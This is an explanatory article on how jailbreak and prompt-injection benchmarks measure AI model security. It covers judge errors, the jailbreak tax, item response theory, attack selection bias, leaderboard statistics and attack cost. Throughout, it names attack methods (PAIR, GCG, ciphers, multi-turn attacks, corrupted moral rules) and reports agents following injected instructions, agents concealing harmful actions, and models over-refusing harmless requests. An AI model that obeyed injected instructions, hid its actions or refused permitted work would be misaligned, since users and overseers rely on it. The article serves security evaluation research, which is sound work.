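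This works well for high breach rates but badly for low ones, where small errors in the FPR matter a lot. If the judge's FPR were 3% instead of 2%, a recorded ASR of 2.9% would give an estimated true rate slightly below zero. Measuring an FPR of about 2% to within half a percentage point takes roughly 3,000 hand-labelled replies that aren't breaches.

It's usually easier for people to check every reply the judge flags. For the better model, they would read 29 replies out of 1,000 and remove the 20 false alarms. They would still miss the one breach the judge didn't flag, but their count would be much closer to the true number.

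Gao recommends correcting the ASR for the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are real breaches. Testers need to measure precision separately for each model. In the example, it is about 31% for the better model and 65% for the worse one, although the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both.

### Published error rates

FAR.AI checked its judge against human labels on 600 replies, and the two agreed on 89.0% of them. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that were not breaches, but it missed 23.6% of real breaches. The miss rate was highest in biology (33%) and lowest in cybersecurity (11.4%).

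The check included 100 randomly chosen replies from GPT-5.5. The judge flagged two as breaches, and human reviewers decided that both flags were errors. The recorded ASR on this sample was therefore 2%, although the reviewers found no real breaches.

The human labels weren't perfect either. FAR.AI's reviewers rechecked the 84 replies on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and overturned 18 of the human labels. They didn't recheck the replies on which the two agreed, so any mistakes they shared remained. The labellers were also experts in attacking models, not in chemistry or biology.

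FAR.AI's judge is cautious about counting breaches, which suits the task of identifying universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal only if it succeeds on at least 75% of the goals in a domain, and a false positive rate of about 2% is very unlikely to push a weak jailbreak over that threshold. However, missed breaches could keep a strong one below it. If the overall error rates applied to every jailbreak, one that worked on 90% of goals would score only about 69%. Timm and colleagues accept that their tests may have found more jailbreaks than they counted.

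They also argue that these errors don't affect comparisons between models. Their evidence supports this for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, for which the judge missed 24.7% and 23.0% of breaches. But the human reviewers confirmed no breaches of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so the judge's miss rate for those models is unknown. The 23.6% figure also depends on the sample, because FAR.AI picked equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies for Gemini and Grok. In a run where most attacks fail, unflagged replies would be much more common, and the judge could miss a larger share of the real breaches.

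Other studies found worse results. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, scored the same models with two newly released judges. For DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, the ASRs differed by about 30%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for every pairing of model and attack, so a judge couldn't do well just by recognising which attacks usually work. The judges performed close to chance.

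These studies used different judges and replies, so they don't establish a typical error rate. A judge that did well in one study may do badly on new models and attacks, so a tester who publishes an ASR should check the judge on a sample of replies from that same test.

### Attacks that fail because the agent can't finish

Sometimes a judge correctly records that an attack failed, but it failed only because the model wasn't capable enough to carry it out. *WASP*, a 2025 benchmark of prompt injection against web agents, found that attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. The agents began to follow the injected instructions but often couldn't complete the attacker's goal, which *WASP* calls "security by incompetence".

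This kind of security is likely to disappear as agents improve. An attack succeeds if the agent starts to follow the injected instructions and then finishes the injected task. If an agent starts in 50% of cases and finishes 20% of the tasks it starts, its ASR is 10%. If a new version finishes 80% of the tasks it starts, the ASR rises to 40%, although the agent is no easier to fool. If the developer also cut the share of attacks that the agent starts to follow from 50% to 30%, the ASR would still be 24%, so the new agent would be more dangerous to use than the old one despite resisting injections better.

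Testers can separate these effects by reporting both how often agents attempt an attack and how often they complete it. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) does this for agents that operate a computer. Agents often attempted attacks on private information, and the paper warns that more capable agents may be able to complete them.

*The Agent in the Middle* (2026) tested whether attacks on web applications still work when they pass through one of three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex or Grok Build). When an attack failed, the researchers checked the records to see whether the agent had refused, cleaned up the input in a way that removed the attack, or made a faulty tool call. The agents carried through between 38 and 40 of 44 attacks, and the differences between them came from execution errors. A ranking based only on how many attacks succeeded would therefore have given the best security score to the agent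 that made the most execution errors. The researchers say that a difference of two attacks is too small to rank the agents.

The study also found that the agents completed legitimate tasks in 76% to 83% of attempts. Without a figure like this, a reader can't tell a secure agent from one that fails at most things. Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 40 benchmarks they examined measure only unsafe behaviour.

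### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

A jailbroken model may give a detailed, confident answer that is wrong. Most judges would count such an answer as a breach, though an attacker who followed it would fail.

Nikolić and colleagues measured this without having to grade dangerous answers. They made models refuse harmless questions whose correct answers were known, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. They used instructions or extra training to make some Llama 3.1 models refuse questions about maths or biology. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs, which triggered the model's own safety training. To help rule out the strange wording as the cause of any mistakes, they also wrote versions about harmless subjects such as unicorns, and used only the problems that the model could solve in that form.

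They call the resulting loss of accuracy the "jailbreak tax":

Jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

For example, if a model normally gets 90% of questions right but only 45% when jailbroken, the tax is 50%. The calculation leaves out questions the jailbroken model still refused, so it measures answer quality separately from the attack's success rate.

The tax varied widely among the eight jailbreaks tested. Attacks in which a second model rewrites the request, such as PAIR, reduced accuracy in maths by up to 92%, while filling the prompt with examples of a model complying reduced it very little. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a similar attack got an answer more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%. An attack's success rate didn't predict its tax, so two attacks with the same success rate could differ greatly in how useful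 they were to an attacker. The tax was also no lower for larger models, across Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Anthropic researchers reached a different conclusion about newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice science questions, most of them about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when set to think for as long as possible. Under the attack the researchers consider the strongest, Opus 4.6 lost 2%.

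The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they used different attacks. Nineteen of Anthropic's 28 jailbreaks disguise the request in a code or cipher. Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, so it's unsurprising that stronger models lost less performance. All 28 use fixed templates, and none has a second model rewrite the request, which was the method with the highest tax in the ETH Zurich study. Even a more capable model can't recover details that a rewritten request has left out. It remains unclear whether rewritten requests would still have a high tax with newer models.

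Anthropic's study is also limited to one company's models. It used harmless questions, on the assumption that accuracy on dangerous ones would drop by a similar amount. The loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all models, it was 21.8% on the set that required the most and 12.0% on the set that required the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost an average of 40%.

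Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop counting on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse. This is sensible when deciding whether a model is safe to release, since an attacker needs only one jailbreak with a low tax. But the study's results for reasoning and agentic tasks don't support the stronger claim, which Timm and colleagues attribute to it, that the tax "disappears" as models become more capable. The ASR from a judge that ignores accuracy may still overstate how much useful help attackers get with long, difficult tasks.

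## How a test separates stronger from weaker models

A test can't tell models apart if its attacks are all too weak or all too strong, even with a perfect judge. Suppose every email in the invented test is so crude that no assistant falls for it. Every assistant scores 0%, and the company can't tell which one is safest. This is a floor effect. If the emails fooled every assistant every time, all would score 100%, which is a ceiling effect.

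### Tests that give everyone the same score

Whether a test hits a ceiling can depend on how the tester counts successful attacks. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes a public contest on Gray Swan's platform in which people attacked 50 agents from ten developers. They broke every agent, so the share of agents broken was 100% and couldn't be used to rank them. But only about one conversation in 25 ended in a violation, so agents could still differ in their rate of violations per conversation.

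Floor effects are easier to miss, because a score near zero looks like a good result. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) put two simple filters between an agent and its tools. One removes private data that a tool doesn't need, and the other deletes suspicious instructions from what the tool returns. On AgentDojo, a widely used test of injections against agents, attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded 57.69% of the time with no defence and 0% of the time with the second filter on. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83% to 74%.

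The researchers added attacks to τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and the same filter cut the rate there to zero. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 68.75% to 16.33%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remainder to that benchmark's scoring, which counts a breach whenever the agent calls one of the attacker's tools, even if the tool is harmless.

They argue that a filter this simple could only do so well because the public benchmarks use weak attacks, and they don't claim to have solved prompt injection. They propose a tougher procedure that tries new kinds of attack when the standard ones fail. In their AgentDojo results, attacks on four rival defences succeeded between 0% and 1.27% of the time. With rates this close to zero, the benchmark could barely separate those four and the filter by security.

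Benchmarks of harmful requests have the same problem. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) looked at results for 77 models on Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 hostile dialogues written by people, and found that 67 of the models behaved safely more than 95% of the time. No model did so on AIR-Bench 2024, which covers 314 finer categories of risk.

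### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method from educational testing that explains why very easy and very hard questions say little about a pupil. It treats the chance of a correct answer as depending on the gap between the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. In a security test, the chance P that an attack succeeds depends on the gap between the attack's strength, b, and the model's resistance, θ:

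P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(b − θ)))

When an attack's strength equals a model's resistance, the attack works half the time. As the gap between them grows, P approaches 1 if strength is greater and 0 if resistance is greater, following an S-shaped curve. The number a is the curve's steepness. (Psychometricians call this the item's "discrimination", but here that word refers to a whole test's power to tell models apart.) An attack with a steep curve nearly always works on models whose resistance is just below its strength and nearly always fails on models whose resistance is just above it.

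The information that one attack gives about a model's resistance is a²P(1 − P). Here are some values for a = 1.5:

| Attack strength minus resistance | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 82% | 0.34 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| −1 | 18% | 0.34 |
| −2 | 5% | 0.10 |
| −2.6 | 2% | 0.04 |

About 13 attacks that work 2% of the time therefore provide as much information as one that works half the time. The standard error of the estimated resistance is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all attacks. A hundred attacks from the middle row give a standard error of 0.13, while a hundred from the bottom row give 0.48.

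Suppose two models' resistance differs by half a unit. An attack whose strength is midway between their resistance levels succeeds 59% of the time on one and 41% on the other. An attack far too weak for both succeeds about 2% of the time on one and 1% on the other. A tester would need far more attempts to detect the difference between the models with the weaker attack.

An attack helps tell models apart only when its strength roughly matches their resistance. The attack emails that best separate two weak assistants may all fail against two strong ones. A benchmark meant to rank all the models on the market therefore needs attacks of many strengths, and its designers have to keep adding stronger ones as models improve.

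### Using the method on safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues fitted this model to six safety benchmarks. On Anthropic Red Team, the 67 models with safety scores above 95% had estimated resistances from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models whose safety scores look nearly identical, at 0.957 and 0.999, were almost five units apart in estimated resistance.

Much of the separation IRT produces comes from its scale rather than from recovering differences that the raw scores had lost. On 1,000 items, a score of 0.957 means 43 failures and a score of 0.999 means one, so the raw scores already show a large difference. The estimated resistances also put models in nearly the same order as the raw scores did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. IRT can't add information that isn't in the attack results. If one model failed once and another failed three times, nobody can say with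 confidence which is safer, however far apart their estimated resistances are.

The method is more useful for choosing items. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted it to eight benchmarks and 192 models. In an adaptive test, a program picks each new item to suit the current estimate of the model's resistance. About ten items chosen this way reproduced a model's score on HarmBench and two other benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The advantage faded with longer tests, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

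IRT can also put models on a common scale when they have faced different items, such as those in two versions of a benchmark. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies by 7.57 percentage points on average, compared with 19.8 points for text models in version 0.5. MLCommons warns readers not to conclude that models have become safer, because the systems, prompts, attacks and judges had all changed. If both versions had shared some attacks and the same judge, testers could have used those attacks to link the two scales.

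Picking the steepest items is risky because an item can look steep just by happening to split one particular group of models neatly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their models into two halves, picked the 25 steepest items on HarmBench using the first half, and checked them on the second. The items kept only 38% of their apparent steepness with an ordinary fit, and 76% with a correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values. Attacks picked because they separate today's models well will therefore probably separate later models less well.

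### Whether resistance is a single quantity

The formula gives each model one resistance value, which implies that a model better at resisting one attack is better at resisting them all. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether one number per model was enough for their eight benchmarks. One number accounted for 47% of the variation between models, while three accounted for 77%. They call these three "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm".

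The first of these is a problem for averaging safety scores, because models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that merely look harmful (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). A model could therefore raise its refusal scores by refusing everything that sounds suspicious. Most of these benchmarks use fixed, fairly plain requests, and none tests injections against agents, so the three factors may not describe how well models resist determined attackers.

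Other evidence suggests that two models can resist one kind of attack about equally well but differ on another. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. When the attacks ran over several turns, the rates were 11.16% and 24.68%. A buyer who saw only the single-message results would have missed GPT-5.4's greater weakness to multi-turn attacks.

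Some attacks make certain models less safe and others safer. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, three systems (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain requests. Perhaps the disguises themselves triggered refusals or garbled the requests. Either way, adding a jailbreak doesn't strengthen a request by a fixed amount.

Attacks can also work best on models that are otherwise hard to break. F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) describes research on a jailbreak that gives the model a corrupted moral rule and asks it to reason from that rule. The attack succeeded 44.8% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and 89.2% on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers think larger models are more likely to work within the framework a user gives them. In an IRT fit, such an attack would have a negative steepness, and including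 many attacks like it would blur or even reverse the ranking.

A single score can still be a useful summary if the tests that go into it give similar results. If they don't, testers should report resistance separately for each kind of attack.

### How two benchmarks chose their attacks

The b3 benchmark comes from Lakera, which sells AI security products, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025, *Breaking Agent Backbones*) collected its attacks through an online game. Players attacked ten imaginary applications, including a travel planner and a legal assistant, and the game randomly assigned each player one of seven models. The players made 194,331 unique attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded.

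The researchers then ran every successful attack again on all seven models and averaged each attack's scores. For each application and each of three levels of defence, they kept the seven attacks with the highest averages. This left 210 attacks, about 0.1% of the total. To test a new model, they run each application's 21 attacks at all three levels, five times each, for a total of 3,150 attempts. The model's score is the average over these attempts, where 0 is best and 1 is worst.

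Bazinska and colleagues picked the strongest attacks they could find. These 210 attacks averaged 0.56 across the seven models, while the weaker attacks that the researchers released publicly averaged 0.18. An attack usually gives the most information about which models are stronger when its average is near 0.5. As models improve, the same 210 attacks will average closer to zero and become less informative.

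The selection rule favours strong attacks regardless of how common they are, although Lakera calls the chosen attacks "the most representative, high-signal examples". It also excludes attacks that exploit a weakness specific to one model, because an attack that works perfectly on one of seven models and never on the others averages only 0.14.

Gray Swan built its indirect prompt injection test from a contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and, in most scenarios, didn't reveal it in its final message. Contestants saw the models under false names, so they couldn't pick one with a reputation for being easy to attack. UK AISI and several AI developers sponsored the contest, and the paper's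 authors include staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were tested.

Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5% on the least resistant, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan then built the benchmark from up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them on every model. Because the benchmark left out failed attacks, the range of success rates widened from 8 points to about 50, from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B.

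### Attacks chosen for breaking a particular model

Reusing successful attacks can bias a comparison against the model they were developed on. Suppose 1,000 emails include 100 that work only on assistant A, 100 that work only on assistant B, and 50 that work on both. The two assistants are equally secure, since 150 emails work on each. But if a tester tries all the emails on A and keeps the 150 that succeed, only 50 of those will work on B. The measured attack success rate would then be 100% for A and 33% for B.

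Dziemian and colleagues tested each model on a set of attacks that included the ones found by breaking that same model. Their data allow an estimate of how much this raised Opus 4.5's score. Opus 4.5 scored 2.5%, so about 67 of the 2,679 attacks worked on it. Contestants had found 44 of the 2,679 by breaking Opus 4.5 itself, and at least half of those worked again. They therefore account for at least 22 of the 67 successes, about a third. Without those 44 attacks, the score would have been 1.7% or less.

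The bias is proportionally smaller for weak models, because many attacks found on other models also work on them. Attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest. The bias could explain part of that difference, since none of the attacks came from breaking the newer model. But at most 369 of the attacks came from breaking Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those had worked on it again, the rest would still have succeeded about 36% of the time, so the newer model was better at resisting these attacks.

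Scores also depend on which models the attacks were taken from. The 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5 worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. Most of the benchmark's attacks came from the weaker models because contestants broke them more often. If Gray Swan had taken equal numbers from each model, every score would probably have been higher, and the gaps between the strongest models might have been quite different.

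Testers can reduce this bias by leaving out the attacks developed on a model when scoring that model, developing attacks on models that won't be in the ranking, or taking equal numbers of attacks from each source model. When Bazinska and colleagues left out each model's own attacks, the b3 ranking didn't change. Their seven source models also scored similarly to models that players had never attacked.

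Other changes affected b3's ranking more. The researchers had a language model adapt the attacks to new applications and then back to the original ones. This weakened the attacks, and the resulting ranking of models correlated at only 0.57 with the original. They report that about 90% of random rankings would match the original less closely. That percentage would be far higher for all 34 models they tested, so the comparison must have covered only a handful. They conclude that attack quality matters more than the choice of applications, which is plausible, but a comparison of so few models can't settle it.

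### Current leaderboards and their margins of error

The best current tests clearly separate good models from bad ones. In the December 2026 results of Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%, according to iAfrica. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, though it is also releasing new benchmarks it developed with Nvidia.

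PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with attacks hidden in the material. PromptArmor sells AI security services, and it presents high success rates against leading models as a selling point of the benchmark. It claims to have the only known benchmark that breaches Gemini 4 Carbon at all, which the tracker's 2.5% contradicts unless the claim came first. Its scores for 22 models run from 2.4% to 91.4%. These are the best six:

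| Model | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | 0.2% to 4.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | 1.4% to 7.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | 3.8% to 11.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | 5.8% to 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | 5.8% to 14.2% |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | 10.1% to 20.3% |

The intervals of neighbouring models overlap. The percentages are consistent with 210 results per model, which would mean 5 breaches of Carbon, 9 of Argon and 16 of Astra. If two equally secure models each faced 210 attacks, a gap as large as that between Carbon and Argon would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. The tracker puts the two Gemini models in the opposite order, by an even smaller margin. Both tests are good evidence that these two models are hard to attack, but they provide little evidence of which is harder.

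Overlapping intervals don't always mean that a difference is due to chance, though. Carbon's interval overlaps slightly with Astra's, but a direct comparison of their breaches, 5 against 16, shows a gap that chance would produce only about once or twice in 100 tests. But 22 models make 231 pairs, and about a dozen of those would pass the usual 5% threshold even if all the models were equally secure, so a surprising difference found by searching a leaderboard may be due to chance.

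F5 Labs, part of another company that sells security products, gives models a security score out of 100. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 98.01, but Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within about 0.6 points of it. F5 Labs says the lead is smaller than it appears.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose a tester wants to tell apart two models whose true breach rates are 2% and 4%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of independent cases needed for each model is roughly:

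n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm risk. For rates of 2% and 4%, the tester needs about 1,140 cases per model. With 210 cases per model, the tester would detect the difference less than a quarter of the time. If stronger attacks raised the rates to 20% and 40%, about 80 cases per model would be enough. A tester may therefore save effort by finding stronger attacks instead of running more weak ones.

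Testers can also get more out of the same attacks by pairing the results, which means comparing how each attack did on both models. Suppose 500 attacks succeed 10 times on model A and 20 times on model B. Treated as two separate samples, these results just miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. But if 8 of the attacks worked on both models, then 2 worked only on A, 12 worked only on B, and 478 failed on both. Only the 14 attacks that worked on just one model help to separate A from B. If the models were equally secure, each of those 14 would be as likely to have worked on A as on B, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.3% of the time.

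Statisticians call this McNemar's test. It helps most when the same attacks tend to succeed against both models. If the 10 and the 20 were all different attacks, pairing would add almost nothing. Anyone who runs every model on the same fixed list of attacks already has the data for the test, but readers can't run it from a leaderboard that shows only a separate interval for each model.

### Attacks that succeed or fail together

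The figure of 1,140 assumes that the cases are independent, but attacks in the same scenario rarely are. If an email assistant can't open attachments, for example, every attack hidden in an attachment fails for the same reason, so the tester learns little more from forty such attacks than from one.

A common correction divides the number of attacks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attacks per scenario and ρ measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks*, a report on a technology site, says that the version of Gray Swan's test used for Opus 5 in July 2026 had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, or about 40 per scenario. A total of 1,130 is almost exactly the number needed to separate 2% from 4%, but with a modest ρ of 0.1, those attacks would count as only about 230 independent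 ones.

In the results that Schneier on Security quoted from that test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark (the best model from another developer), and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Gaps that large would probably remain after any reasonable correction. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is less certain. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once, the one-attempt success rates of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 5 mean about six successes and two, respectively.

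The contest results show how misleading a confidence interval can be when its calculation ignores clustering. For agents that use tools, Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is that narrow because it was calculated as if about 90,000 attempts were independent. But the tool-use attempts covered only 18 scenarios, and according to the paper, a small number of skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A second contest with different scenarios and contestants could easily produce a success rate outside that range.

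The intervals for b3 measure only how much a model's score would change if someone ran the same test again. Bazinska and colleagues calculate them by resampling the five repeated runs of each attack, while keeping the attacks and applications the same. A company choosing a model for its own application needs to know how much the score would change with 210 other attacks or ten other applications. To estimate that, testers would have to resample whole applications, and with only ten of them the intervals would be much wider.

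### Whether security scores just track capability

A test can separate models well and still measure the wrong thing. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability, and they warned of "safetywashing", the presentation of capability gains as safety gains. If the same were true of security benchmarks, they would add little to a ranking of models by general capability.

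The results from Gray Swan's contest suggest only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores were breached slightly less often, but the correlation was only −0.31, so the scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in attack success rates. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3, so the data don't rule out a strong link.

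Bazinska and colleagues found a clearer link on b3, where models that did better on an index of agents' abilities also tended to be more secure. But GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the two most capable models in the comparison, came 8th and 14th for security. A model's size made no meaningful difference. Turning on reasoning improved most models' scores but worsened those of the smallest ones.

In F5 Labs' rankings for August 2026, the more capable models were sometimes, but not always, more secure. Claude Fable 5 was first for both capability and security. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), was fourth of 31 for capability but 24th for security, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was sixth and 28th. Grok 4.5 was xAI's most capable model on the list, but its security score was 45.20, compared with 70.28 for the earlier Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 also did worst on FrontierBreach, so its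 low score probably isn't specific to F5 Labs' test.

Drawing on his team's work at UK AISI, Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks* that more capable models are a little harder to break, but that the large improvements have come from developers deliberately investing in safeguards, such as separate classifiers that look for harmful conversations. General capability can't explain why, as he points out, the same model can be much harder to jailbreak for help with biological weapons than for other harmful requests. He attributes this difference to developers concentrating on biological weapons.

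Capability and security could also be correlated without either causing the other, because the companies that can afford to train the most capable models can also afford to protect them. A correlation alone therefore doesn't show that a security benchmark is really a capability test. Comparing models of similar capability is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attackers in Gray Swan's contest succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

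## Measuring the effort a breach takes

When attackers eventually break every model, testers can still compare how much effort each one took to break. Dziemian and colleagues report that attackers in Gray Swan's contest achieved all 37 goals counted in the final results against both Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, but needed more attempts per success against DeepSeek V3.1.

Security engineers have long rated systems by their "work factor", the amount of computation an attacker needs to break in. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. In its hypothetical example, two models are asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One writes it immediately, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models an attack success rate of 100%, though the second took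 ten times as much work.

### Attempts, hours, computation and money

The simplest measure of effort is the number of attempts up to the first success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so a 1% chance means about 100 attempts.

The tester has to decide how to count goals that attackers never meet. Suppose the tester of the email assistant allows 20 attempts at each of 50 goals. Attackers meet 30 goals after an average of seven attempts each, and fail all 20 attempts at each of the other 20. The average of seven ignores those 400 failed attempts. Dividing all 610 attempts by the 30 successes gives about 20 attempts per success. This is the standard estimate when all goals are equally hard, but when they aren't, it can still be far too low for the hardest ones.

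False alarms from the judge also make a model look easier to break, because the attacker stops at the first reply the judge flags. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, no model could appear to need more than about 100 attempts on average.

Attempts also differ in the effort they take. GCG, for example, runs a long search before it gets a single reply. Testers can measure effort in expert hours and computation, and can combine the two by setting a price for each. FAR.AI did this in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that the cost of a breach varied more than a hundredfold among four models.

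Whether a costly attack is worth the money depends on the model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared a costly search, which tries many versions of a request, with a single persuasive message. Against Claude Fable 5.1, the persuasive message succeeded in 7.63% of attempts, within one percentage point of the search's success rate. The same kind of message succeeded in 3.00% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.42% against Fable 5. An attacker gains little by paying for the search against Fable 5.1, and a test that used only the search would not show how well the cheaper persuasive message works.

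### How long experts take

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) contains the best-known figures for expert time. It compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. Since a universal jailbreak works on most requests in a domain, the attacker spends this time once rather than for every request.

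The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours doesn't show that models in general became 40 times harder to jailbreak. UK AISI doesn't name the models, so one developer may have improved its safeguards, or a more careful developer may have released the second model. Davies said in his talk that his team took about 30 minutes to break some developers' latest models and about five hours to break others. He also described a single model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

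The two times also measure different work. The expert broke the first model with an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes don't include the time it took to develop that attack. The second model required a new attack.

Each figure appears to come from a single search, so luck matters too. As a rough model, suppose an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any minute of searching. A single seven-hour search would be consistent with a true average anywhere from about 2 to 277 hours. But a 42-fold gap is still hard to explain by luck alone. If two models took the same time on average, the second search would last at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time. It would last at least ten times as long about 9% of the time, so a tenfold gap between one pair of searches is much weaker evidence that the models differ.

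More recent figures don't show a further rise. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 system card (the safety document released with the model) that UK AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours.

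These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which concerned biological misuse. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI's testers could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and immediately see how the filters classified each message. Real attackers don't have this access, so they would probably need longer. The testers may also have improved. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defences get better, so safeguards could improve while the time to break them stays the same. He calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

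### How much computation an attack uses

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Running L tokens of text through a model with N parameters takes about 2NL FLOPs. This count doesn't depend on the speed of the attacker's hardware, and researchers can use it to compare attacks that work in very different ways.

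The tests used three attacks. The first puts the request into a ready-made template, chosen at random from eight. Each step takes one reply from the target and one reading by the judge. The second is PAIR, which also runs a model to rewrite the request. The third is GCG, which tests 128 candidate strings at every step and calculates which changes look promising. At each step, this search takes about as much compute as running the target 131 times.

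For each attack, the researchers allowed up to ten steps per goal, stopping early if the judge recorded a success. They plotted the share of goals met against the average computation used and called the result a risk-compute curve. One summary of the curve is the computation needed to meet half the goals.

Here are their results for two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The developer gave the SafeRL version extra safety training. Computation is in teraFLOPs (trillions of operations).

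| Attack | Goals met in ten steps, ordinary | Goals met in ten steps, SafeRL | Computation to meet half, ordinary | Computation to meet half, SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| GCG | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189.0 |

The extra training helped against PAIR, helped slightly against templates and made the model easier to break with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used attacks in ordinary language, while GCG produces strings unlike anything a person would write. Protection also varied by subject. With templates, meeting half the goals on the SafeRL version took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime.

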